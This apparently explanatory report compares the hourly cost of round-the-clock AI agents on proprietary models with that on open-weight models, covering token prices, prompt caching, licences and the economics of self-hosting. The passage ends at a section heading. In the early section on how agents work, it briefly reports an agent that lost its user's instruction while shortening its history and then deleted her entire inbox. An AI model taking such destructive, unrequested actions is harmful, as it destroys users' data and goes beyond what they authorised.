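# Open-weight AI agents that run around the clock: what they cost and who can afford large-scale autonomous work

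## What is an open-weight agent, and what does it mean to run one continuously?

An open-weight agent is a program that carries out tasks by repeatedly prompting a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, sometimes under licence conditions. The program turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. An always-on agent does this day and night without a person starting each task.

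Companies also build agents on proprietary models, which only the maker and the hosts it licenses can run. The difference affects cost because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without paying its maker for every word. It matters more because open-weight models trailed the best proprietary ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in May 2026.

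### How an agent works

A large language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model can predict text, and they hold much of what the model has learned (Scientific American, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Open-weight models range from under one billion parameters to nearly three trillion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is at the top of that range, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes.

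Inference means running a trained model to produce text. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and most suppliers charge by the token.

Suppose a shop's export function crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, and someone gives the bug report to an agent. The steps below follow Bolin's (2026) description of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

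1. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools that the model may call, a note on which folders it may change, and the bug report.
2. It sends the prompt to a server that holds the model. The server converts the text to tokens, and the model generates new tokens one after another. Here they form a request to search the code for the export function.
3. The program runs the search and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
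4. It sends the whole prompt again, now longer. Over the next few rounds the model requests a look at one file, a change to one line and a run of the tests. A test fails, the error message joins the prompt, and the model proposes a second change.
5. The tests pass. The model generates an ordinary message with no tool request in it, and the loop stops.

Each request in this design includes the whole history, so the agent reads far more than it writes. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance tasks, about 97% of all tokens were input.

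If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d tokens, the total input over N steps is NP + dN(N−1)/2. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more at each step and 20 steps, the model reads 580,000 tokens, although the last prompt has only 48,000. Doubling the number of steps to 40 more than triples the total.

Suppliers limit this with prompt caching. The server saves its work on the part of the prompt it has already processed and reuses it if the next prompt begins in exactly the same way. Bolin notes that the computation then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. The bill still has a squared term, because suppliers charge a much lower rate for cached tokens but charge it each time they are reused. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model in December 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output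 tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, the bug fix costs about $0.73 with perfect caching and $4.88 with none, excluding any fee for storing the cache.

Every model has a context window, the most tokens it can handle in one call, so a prompt cannot grow indefinitely. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. An agent that runs for weeks has to do this many times, or else keep notes in a file and start each round afresh. It can lose instructions in the process. Fortune (2026) reported that this happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Her agent had worked well in a test inbox for weeks, but in her real inbox it lost her original instruction and deleted everything.

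An agent's loop and its model are separate pieces of software. Yue's agent used OpenClaw, a program that ran on a Mac mini in her home, but the model may have run elsewhere. Many people connected OpenClaw to Anthropic's Claude models over the internet. Codex's command-line program is open source and can likewise send its prompts to any server with a compatible interface. The price of the model's work, which is this report's subject, depends mostly on the model rather than the loop.

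### Open weights and open source

People often call any model they can download "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more strictly. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The release must include the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must describe it.

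An open-weight release may contain little more than the parameters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the requirement on data. Some models are fully open, however. According to the same report, a Swiss public consortium released its weights, data and training code together.

The missing data may not matter much to someone who only wants an agent to fix bugs, since the weights are enough to run and adapt the model. But users can't learn from the weights alone how the model came to behave as it does. "We might not know what's in there," Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American.

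Licences have a more direct effect on cost. Some open-weight models come with standard permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow commercial use and resale. Others add conditions, several of which the programmer Simon Willison has collected on his weblog (Willison (2026) covers the first three below):

- Kimi K2 and K2.5 require a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.
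- Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models, and that take in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.
- Devstral 2, from the French company Mistral, gives no rights at all to a company with monthly revenue above $20 million.
- MiniMax M2.7 requires written permission for commercial use, according to BestHub, which also describes a dispute over whether writing code on one's own machine counts as commercial.

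A private user or a small firm can ignore the first three. The MiniMax clause could apply to a freelance programmer. The K3 clause applies to hosts, and Interconnected calls its threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot therefore keeps some influence over what K3 costs when other companies host it, even though the weights are free to download.

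### Four ways to pay

| | Who owns the hardware | Who sets the price | Who can cut off service | What one more hour costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered access to a proprietary model | The maker or a licensed cloud company | Usually the maker | The maker or the cloud company | The price of every token in that hour |
| Flat subscription | Usually the maker | The maker | The maker | Nothing up to the plan's limit, then metered rates or a wait |
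| Third-party hosting of an open-weight model | The host, or its own landlord | The host | The host, though the user can move to another | The price of every token, at the host's rate |
| Self-hosting | The user, or a firm that rents out machines | The hardware seller or landlord, and the electricity company | On rented machines, the landlord; on owned ones, no AI supplier | Electricity on an idle machine the user owns; rent on a machine hired for that hour |

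Metered prices rise and fall, and the user can't control them. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 a fifth cheaper than the previous version. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doubled in price on 1 December, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) reproduces the pricing schedule.

For a while, subscriptions seemed to be the cheapest way to run an agent all night. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system that tested and repaired two software products for seven weeks and produced more than 1,094 accepted code changes. It ran on flat-rate plans, and its tooling cost a total of $305 to $405 a month. Roy concludes that further rounds cost effectively nothing. That was true within the plans' limits, which the supplier sets.

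In early April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use Claude subscriptions to run outside agent tools such as OpenClaw and required metered payment instead, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. In May, it announced that subscribers could use such tools again, but that the usage would draw on a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Zed, which makes a code editor, said the credit would start on 15 June at $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Once the credit ran out, users would pay standard metered rates or wait for the next month.

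Third-party hosts also charge by the token. When Moonshot released K3's weights, seven hosts were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Having several sellers didn't lower prices much, at least at first, but it meant that other companies could serve customers Moonshot couldn't. Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

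Self-hosting means paying for a machine instead of paying per token. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a single Nvidia B300 processor at around $7 an hour. A user can also buy the machine. The small firm Wildpines (2026) says it runs nine agents with MiniMax M2.5 on two local units drawing 120 watts. MiniMax M2.5 is an open-weight model whose maker has advertised an hour of continuous work for one dollar.

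### The cost of one more hour

Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more unit of work after the user has paid the fixed costs. With metered access there are hardly any fixed costs, so the thousandth hour costs about as much as the first if the agent does similar work in it. This is also true of an open-weight model on someone else's servers, though the rate may be lower than for a proprietary model. With a subscription, the marginal cost is zero until the user reaches the limit, and then it jumps.

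On one's own hardware, the marginal cost of another hour of work depends on whether the machine has spare capacity. If 120 watts is the total for both of Wildpines' units, they use 0.12 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs less than two cents at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This leaves out the price of the machines, which the firm had to pay whether or not the agents worked that night. Once the machines are full, another hour's work has to wait or needs more hardware, and the marginal cost is far higher than the price of the electricity.

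Rented machines fall in between. Keeping the $7 processor for another hour costs $7 even if the agent does nothing. But running a second agent on it during that hour adds almost nothing to the bill, as long as the processor has spare capacity.

### What always-on agents do

Many agents work unattended without being always-on. Stripe's *Minions* reports that engineers at the payments company merge more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, but a typical run begins when somebody sends a message, and people review every change. An always-on agent needs some other trigger, such as a timer, an alarm or a new item in a queue.

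Sashiko starts a review when someone proposes a change to Linux, the operating system kernel. In March 2026, Gushchin announced in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that the system was reviewing every change sent to the main Linux mailing list and several others. He tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, and it found 53% of them. He had no comparable figure for false alarms. His impression from reading its reviews was that it was seldom badly wrong but sometimes raised trivial points, which maintainers still have to read. Sashiko's code is open source and works with several models, but the public service ran on Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google, Gushchin's employer, supplied the computing.

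Research agents can work for weeks with only occasional human direction. In *Deep Researcher Agent*, Zhang (2026) ran four machine-learning projects for more than 30 days, in which agents planned experiments, wrote the code, started the training runs and used the results to choose the next experiment. The agents completed over 500 rounds of this process, and Zhang gave new directions about once every three to five days. In the most successful project, the target measure improved by 52% from its starting point, with most of the gain in the first 50 experiments.

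During a training run, an ordinary script checked every 15 minutes that the run was still going, so there were no tokens to pay for. Zhang reports an average model cost of $0.08 a day, but his breakdown by stage adds up to $0.16. His estimate for an agent that keeps asking the model for updates is over $50 a day in one place and $1.60 in another. Using the script saves money, but how much is uncertain, and none of these figures includes the cost of the four servers that did the training.

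The open-weight examples are less detailed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports that one of the company's engineering teams left an agent in charge of monitoring, incident response and system operations for five days, but gives no cost or error rate. Wildpines' agents collect and process data from 22 Reddit forums, 24 YouTube channels and 16 news feeds around the clock. Both accounts come from the companies, and Moonshot was promoting its own model.

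Agents that run around the clock vary widely in how much they use the model. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a project that lasted about ten weeks, the agent was active for roughly 10% of the time, and the rest went on training runs and waiting for machines. A person still watched over it for one to two hours a day during active phases. Moonshot, by contrast, describes a 12-hour coding run with more than 4,000 tool calls. Token use varies too. Zhang's agent used about 50,000 tokens in a day. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reproduced an example in which Sashiko read 1,795,946 tokens and wrote 2,506 to review one proposed change, about 36 times as many as Zhang's agent used in a day.

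## What does an hour of continuous agent work cost?

When the Chinese company MiniMax released its open-weight model M2.5 in February 2026, it advertised that the model could run continuously for $1 an hour, and that four copies could run for a year for $10,000. Those figures included the text the model writes but very little of what it reads. Agents read far more than they write, so the hourly price depends heavily on what the supplier charges for rereading text the model has already processed. In mid-2026, one developer's coding agents cost about $13 an hour on Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The same number of tokens would cost about $7 on Claude Fable 5.2, and perhaps less than $1 on a cheap open-weight model.

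### The one-dollar hour

MiniMax sold M2.5 in two versions that differed only in speed. The faster one generated 100 tokens per second and cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens. At that speed, an hour of output was 360,000 tokens and cost $0.86. The remaining $0.14 of the claimed $1 bought about 450,000 input tokens, so the claim holds only if the model reads little more than it writes.

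The slower version wrote 50 tokens per second at half the price per token. An hour of its output cost $0.22, and MiniMax put the total cost of the hour at $0.30. The $10,000 figure applies to this version, since four copies at $0.30 an hour cost $10,512 over a year. Four copies at $1 an hour would cost about $35,000.

Test results in the same announcement show how much input, the text a model reads, the claim leaves out. MiniMax tested M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to repair, and the model used an average of 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes per task. Even if it had written at 100 tokens per second the entire time, it would have produced only 137,000 of those tokens, so at least 96% must have been input. An hour at that pace would use 9.3 million tokens and cost between $2.80 and $3.50 without caching. Caching would lower the cost, but the announcement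 gives no price for cached text.

### What the bill consists of

An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, so most of its bill is for input. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites data from the cloud-spending tracker Vantage showing that input makes up about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session.

Prompt caching keeps continuous agent work affordable. The server stores a set of intermediate numbers for each token for reuse. These numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so a change near the start of the prompt makes the stored numbers for every later token useless.

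The cost of an hour is then:

**hourly cost = output tokens × output price + new input × input price + cached input × cache price**

Prices are in dollars per million tokens, so the token counts should be in millions too. Some suppliers also charge for putting text into the cache. Anthropic charges this fee instead of the ordinary input price for that text. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Fable 5.2's prices per million tokens as $10 for storing text for five minutes, $16 for storing it for an hour, $8 for ordinary input and $0.20 for reading from the cache.

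A cache miss happens when the server can't find the stored work and has to process the prompt from the beginning. With a prompt of 480,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, a cache read costs about 10 cents. A miss costs $4.80, or 50 times as much, if the program stores the text again for five minutes. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* covers some of the causes of misses. The stored copy can expire while the agent is idle, or someone can change the tool definitions at the top of the prompt. The agent program also causes a miss when it shortens its own history.

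Cache expiry matters most for agents that spend much of the day waiting. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 wakes every 15 minutes, reads 100,000 tokens of instructions and notes, and checks for work. A five-minute cache has always expired by then, so the agent pays $1 to store the same text each time, or $96 a day. Without a cache, it would pay $77 a day. With a one-hour cache, it pays $1.60 once and then two cents each time it wakes, because every use restarts the hour, for a total of about $3.50 a day. An ordinary script that wakes the agent only when something has changed, like the one Zhang used to monitor training runs, costs even less.

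### How much the bill varies

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of what agents use tokens for. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2, tried each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times, all using the same open-source agent program.

On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation of several turns with a model about a coding problem, and about 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle that a model answers in one go. Most of the extra tokens were input. Mane and others describe the 1,200 figure as a comparison with one turn of a chat, but the study compared whole conversations.

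The study also found that cached input was the largest cost on Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks, despite its low price per token. That cost rose steadily as the history grew. Sudden jumps in cost came from steps that added a lot of new text, such as opening a file or running the tests.

When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already worked on.

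Expensive tasks are also hard to identify in advance. Human experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer were only weakly related to token use. About 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. The models did no better when Bai and colleagues asked them to predict their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models underestimated.

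Over hundreds of tasks a month, much of this variation should average out. A single agent that gets stuck overnight is a bigger problem, because models tend to keep working on tasks they can't solve. On 100 problems that every model failed, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per problem than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the difference was under half a million. All eight models are old, and newer ones may be better at stopping, but a spending limit is still a sensible precaution. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting for one.

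### One measured hour

SWE-bench tasks are short and separate, while an always-on agent works for weeks. Better evidence for that comes from Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, who logged 28 days of one developer's agents on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in May and June. The agents ran around the clock, partly unattended. Dividing the totals by the 672 hours in the period gives this average hour:

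| | Tokens per hour | Price per million | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not stored | 1,459 | $5.00 | $0.01 |
| New input, stored in the cache | 160,804 | $6.25 | $1.01 |
| Cached input | 22,622,053 | $0.50 | $11.31 |
| Output | 29,995 | $25.00 | $0.75 |
| **Total** | **22,814,311** | | **$13.07** |

The agents made about 47 requests an hour. The average prompt was 480,000 tokens, of which only about 3,400 were new, and the average reply was about 630 tokens. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input. Without caching, an hour would have cost $115.

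The developer's agents wrote a twelfth as many tokens as in the hour that MiniMax described and read about 50 times as many. At the speeds that Peng and colleagues list for these two models, writing 30,000 tokens takes less than nine minutes. For the rest of the hour, the agents were waiting for tools, for the model to read its prompt or for the developer.

The hour was also unusually expensive. According to Anthropic's cost guide, companies spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day on Claude Code, and 90% of users stay below $30. This developer's agents cost about as much in an hour as the average developer's use does in a day. They ran at the highest reasoning setting and kept very long histories. A program that shortened its history sooner would have read much less, though it might have lost information it needed.

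### The same hour at later prices

The table below applies later prices to the same token counts. The last column shows a hypothetical hour with the same number of requests and the same new text and output, but with prompts that average 80,000 tokens. It leaves out the cost of shortening the history.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Cached input | Output | Measured hour | With shorter prompts |
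|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7/4.8 | May–June 2026 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $13.07 | $3.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $7.34 | $3.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $5.93 | $2.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | October 2026 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2.97 | $1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Higher rate applies | $0.07 |
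| **Open-weight** | | | | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | $2.00 | $0.20* | $10.00 | $5.15 | $1.35 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | $1.40 | $0.14* | $4.40 | $3.53 | $0.87 |
| MiniMax M3 | July 2026 | $0.30 | $0.03* | $1.20 | $0.76 | $0.19 |

*Prices are per million tokens. An asterisk marks a cached price that is an assumption, set at a tenth of the input price. The Claude figures include five-minute storage, which is assumed to cost 25% more than ordinary input on Sonnet and Haiku, as it does on the larger models.*

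The Fable and Opus 5.5 prices come from Franzen. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists Sonnet's input and output prices, and Rijo (2026) gives its cached price in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists Haiku's input and output prices, and the price-comparison page *Claude Haiku 5.5 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists its cached price. The Kimi K3.1 Pro prices are the launch prices of 23 October, which Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model was then available only through Moonshot's service, with the weights due by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Peng and colleagues list the July prices of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and of MiniMax M3, the successor to M2.5.

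Fable 5.2 costs 27 times as much as MiniMax M3 per input token and 33 times as much per output token. For the measured hour, it costs less than ten times as much, because most of the tokens are cached and Anthropic discounts those heavily. For the same reason, the hour costs only 13% less with Kimi K3.1 Pro than with Opus 5.5, even though Kimi's input and output prices are half as high.

Running an agent all year at this rate would cost about $64,000 on Fable 5.2, $45,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro and $6,700 on MiniMax M3. So an hour of real agent work on a MiniMax model may indeed cost less than a dollar, but this depends on the discounted price for cached text, which MiniMax did not include in its original calculation. If M3's host gave no such discount, the hour would cost $6.87, nearly as much as on Fable.

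The price of reading from the cache has also fallen faster than other prices. Until September 2026, it was $1.00 per million tokens on Fable 5. Anthropic cut it to $0.25 with Fable 5.1, without changing its other prices, and then to $0.20 with Fable 5.2. The measured hour would have cost about $26 on Fable 5, so its price fell by 72% in little more than two months, while input and output prices fell by only 20%.

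The effect was smaller but still large for another developer. In *Two Meters*, paddo (2026) went through ten days of his own Claude Code logs and found that cached input made up 67% of the cost on Fable 5, and output 12%. The September cut reduced the cost of his Fable 5.1 work by 43%.

Cached prices probably matter less for most users than they did in the measured hour. In October, Anthropic halved the price of cached input on Sonnet 5.5, which would have made this hour 43% cheaper. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the saving at around 20% for most agent work. With the shorter prompts in the last column of the table, the saving would be 25%, so that column is likely to be a better guide to ordinary use. In that column, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 37% cheaper than Opus 5.5, and MiniMax M3 costs about an eighteenth as much as Fable 5.2.

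These figures assume the cache works as well as it did for this developer, who got 99.3% of the input from it. In a sample session in Anthropic's cost guide, the share is 91%. At 91%, the measured hour would cost about $26 on Fable 5.2 and $8.50 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. A badly managed cache therefore adds more to the cost of an expensive model, and the open-weight model regains much of its cost advantage.

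### Where the prices overlap

Open-weight models aren't always cheaper. Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same input and output prices, but the measured hour costs 42% less on Sonnet because its cached price is lower. This result depends on an assumed cached price of $0.20 for Kimi, which would have to fall to about $0.10 to match Sonnet.

Among the cheapest models, Haiku 5.5 costs less than MiniMax M3 for both input and output. With the shorter prompts, an hour costs 7 cents on Haiku and 19 cents on M3. Even if M3's cached tokens were free, an hour on M3 would still cost 8 cents. Under MiniMax's method, which counts almost only output tokens, an hour at 100 tokens per second would cost 18 cents on Haiku, compared with 86 cents on M2.5 in February.

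Haiku's price covers prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Rijo reports, and longer ones cost more. The agents in the measured hour had prompts of 480,000 tokens, so the higher price would have applied. Haiku is also a small model, which Anthropic recommends for quick, repetitive jobs such as summaries and database queries. It suits an agent that sorts incoming messages all night better than one that has to keep a large codebase in context. MiniMax M3's price is from July, and other open-weight models may cost less by now.

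Prices for larger proprietary models are close together. Franzen's comparison lists Meta's Muse Wonder at $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 for shorter prompts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was due to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol launched at $2 and $10, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5.5. Models with the same list prices can produce quite different bills for the same work, as the comparison between Kimi and Sonnet shows.

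### Why a token isn't a fixed amount of work

The table uses the same token count for every model, but the real counts would differ because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude 4.7, and the same text now counts as about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5. All the Claude models in the table use the new tokenizer, so their figures can be compared with one another, but the open-weight models use other tokenizers. If Kimi's tokenizer produced a quarter fewer tokens from the same text, an hour of Kimi's work would cost $3.86 instead of $5.15.

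Models also differ in how many tokens they use on the same problems. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap remained on the problems that all the models solved. Kimi K2 had the highest cost of the eight models and the lowest success rate, despite its low price per token.

The reasoning setting can affect cost as much as the choice of model. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same at its maximum setting but cost $12.82 per task, even though its input and output prices are half of Fable's. At its own maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down. Franzen reports these figures from Anthropic's tests.

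The hourly cost also depends on how fast the model runs. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast. It charges twice as much for new input and output on this version, but the same for cached input. The tokens used in the measured hour would cost $5.77 on the faster version, only 12% more than on the ordinary one, and the agents would finish sooner. If they used the time saved to start the next task, the cost per hour would rise even though the work itself cost no more.

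## When is it cheaper to run the model on one's own hardware?

Self-hosting is cheaper than paying by the token when enough agents share a machine to keep it busy. One person's agents are rarely enough, even if they run day and night. In the summer of 2026, an engineer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron switched from Claude to an open-weight model on the company's own chips. Including repairs and running costs, the company's machine was 40% cheaper than Claude if colleagues shared it and 44% more expensive if one person had sole use of it. Anthropic's later price cuts would have eliminated the saving, and paying for the same open-weight model by the token would have been cheaper still. At late-2026 rental prices, hardware that can hold a model of that size needs about 30 to 45 always-on agents before it costs less than paying by the token.

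### Utilisation

A machine costs about the same per hour whether it is working or idle, so the cost of each token depends on how many tokens the machine gets through. Utilisation is the share of its capacity that does useful work:

**cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)**

The research firm SemiAnalysis tests how fast various chips run open-weight models. In its *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar*, each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An AMD MI355X chip cost a large cloud company $1.50 an hour to own and run in July 2026. When each user received 43 tokens per second, the cost was $0.089 per million tokens, input and output combined, which implies about 17 million tokens an hour at full load.

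| Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 million | $1.78 |
| 30% | 5.1 million | $0.30 |
| 80% | 13.5 million | $0.11 |

In February, MiniMax charged about $0.27 per million tokens for the same mix of input and output on the slower version of M2.5. The owner's cost per million tokens falls below that once utilisation reaches 33%.

Most users pay far more for hardware than a large cloud company does. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning Nvidia's B200 chip at $1.73 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $9.52 on 28 November, more than five times as much. Someone renting the AMD chip at just three times the owner's cost would have to keep it fully loaded all the time to match MiniMax's price.

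A machine used only during a 40-hour week has a utilisation of at most 24%. Agents that work at night and at weekends can raise this, which makes self-hosting more attractive for continuous work than for an office chatbot. But an always-on agent doesn't use the model all the time. The Pegatron engineer's agents ran around the clock for 28 days and wrote 5.06 million tokens, which takes 7.6 hours at the machine's speed of about 185 tokens per second. The machine could have done much more, even allowing for the time the model spent reading prompts.

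### How one machine serves many agents

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. If forty agents are waiting for their next token, the chip can read the weights once and compute a token for each of them. Engineers call this batching, and it is much of the reason a token costs a busy host less than it costs a lone user.

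Pegatron's machine had four B200 chips, which would have rented for $16 an hour in total. If it ran GLM-5.2 nonstop in a single stream at 185 tokens per second, it would produce 666,000 tokens an hour at a cost of $24 per million. In July, the metered price for the same model's output was $4.40 per million tokens. Running ten streams at once, each at the same speed, would lower the machine's cost to $2.40 per million.

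Each request runs more slowly when the system handles more of them at once. On the AMD chips, SemiAnalysis measured 43 tokens per second for each user with about 43 requests in progress. To give each user 81 tokens per second, the system could handle only about six requests at once, and the cost rose from $0.089 to $0.192 per million tokens. Agents that work overnight can usually tolerate the slower speed, so they are better suited to large, cheaper batches than chats in which a person is waiting for a reply.

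Memory also limits batch size. The server stores intermediate results for each active conversation, so an agent with a very long history takes up as much space as several agents with shorter ones.

### Why memory sets the smallest purchase

A model's weights must all fit in the chips' memory before it can serve even one agent at full speed, so the smallest usable machine depends on the model's size rather than the amount of work.

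Most large open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's specialized parts, called experts. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses about 40 billion for each token. This greatly reduces the weights read and the arithmetic done per token, so fewer chips can run the model at a useful speed. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the experts. Tokens from different agents also tend to use different experts, so these models need larger batches to get the full benefit of sharing each read of the weights among agents.

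Storing the weights with fewer bits reduces the memory they need. At the usual 16 bits each, GLM-5.2's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill eight B200s and leave no room for conversations. Pegatron used a version in Nvidia's 4-bit format, which averages 4.5 bits per weight because every 16 weights share an 8-bit scaling factor. Some parts of the model stay at higher precision, so the whole file is about 465 gigabytes. It fits on four B200s, which have about 750 gigabytes in total.

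An operator with a small workload still has to pay for the minimum hardware needed to run the model. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) modelled whether language models would pay for themselves in the centres where companies investigate security alerts. Its assumptions for a centre with 1,000 alerts a day imply about 21 million tokens a day. The paper prices its most accurate proprietary model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so those tokens would cost about $110 a day.

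Casoria and colleagues' most accurate self-hosted model has 180 billion parameters and needs five of Nvidia's older H100 chips at 16 bits per weight. At $8 an hour each, roughly the average on-demand price at the three largest cloud companies in September, the chips cost $960 a day. They conclude that this cost exceeds the value of the analysts' time saved at typical alert volumes.

That conclusion depends on how the centre runs the model. At 4.5 bits per weight, two H100s would be enough, at $384 a day. Specialist cloud companies also charge less than the large ones. The going rate in mid-October was $2.74 an hour per H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so two would cost $132 a day, close to the metered bill. However, when one copy of the model can't keep up with the alerts, the centre has to pay for a whole second copy,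 which is mostly idle at first.

### One engineer, two models

The best evidence on self-hosted agents comes from Peng and colleagues' study of the Pegatron engineer, who was also its first author. The study compared two consecutive 28-day periods of the engineer's work on the same production software. In the first, the engineer used Claude with Claude Code as the agent program. The measured hour in the previous section comes from this period. In the second, from 8 June to 5 July 2026, the engineer used GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 on Pegatron's chips, with an open-source agent program called Opencode. The agents added about 76,000 lines of code in the first period and 80,000 in the second, excluding documentation.

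The Claude bill at list prices was $8,785. The GLM bill is harder to define, because the chips belonged to a larger cluster that other people also used. Peng and colleagues priced the smallest set of chips that could run GLM-5.2, a tray of four B200s, at the market rent of $4 per chip-hour. Reserving the tray for all 672 hours would cost $10,752, while charging the engineer for only 160 hours, a standard working month, gives $2,560. Neither figure measures how much of the tray the engineer used.

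They then added the cost of running the hardware and repairing the code:

| 28 days | Claude, metered | GLM, shared tray | GLM, reserved tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or hardware | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Operations | – | $893 | $893 |
| Repair labour | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| **Total** | **$9,774** | **$5,859** | **$14,051** |
| Compared with Claude | | 40.1% less | 43.8% more |

Operating costs are mostly electricity and cooling, at $813, with small shares of an engineer's salary and the cost of the building. For labour, Peng and colleagues assumed that each repair took 15 minutes of a developer's time at $35 an hour, whichever model wrote the code.

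The tray stays cheaper than Claude as long as the engineer pays for no more than about 405 of its 672 hours. By the same arithmetic, two such engineers who split a reserved tray would each save about 11% compared with Claude at the prices of the time. When Peng and colleagues varied wages, rents and repair times together, the saving from the shared tray ranged from 9% to 56%. The reserved tray always cost at least 10% more than Claude.

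### What went wrong with the cheaper code

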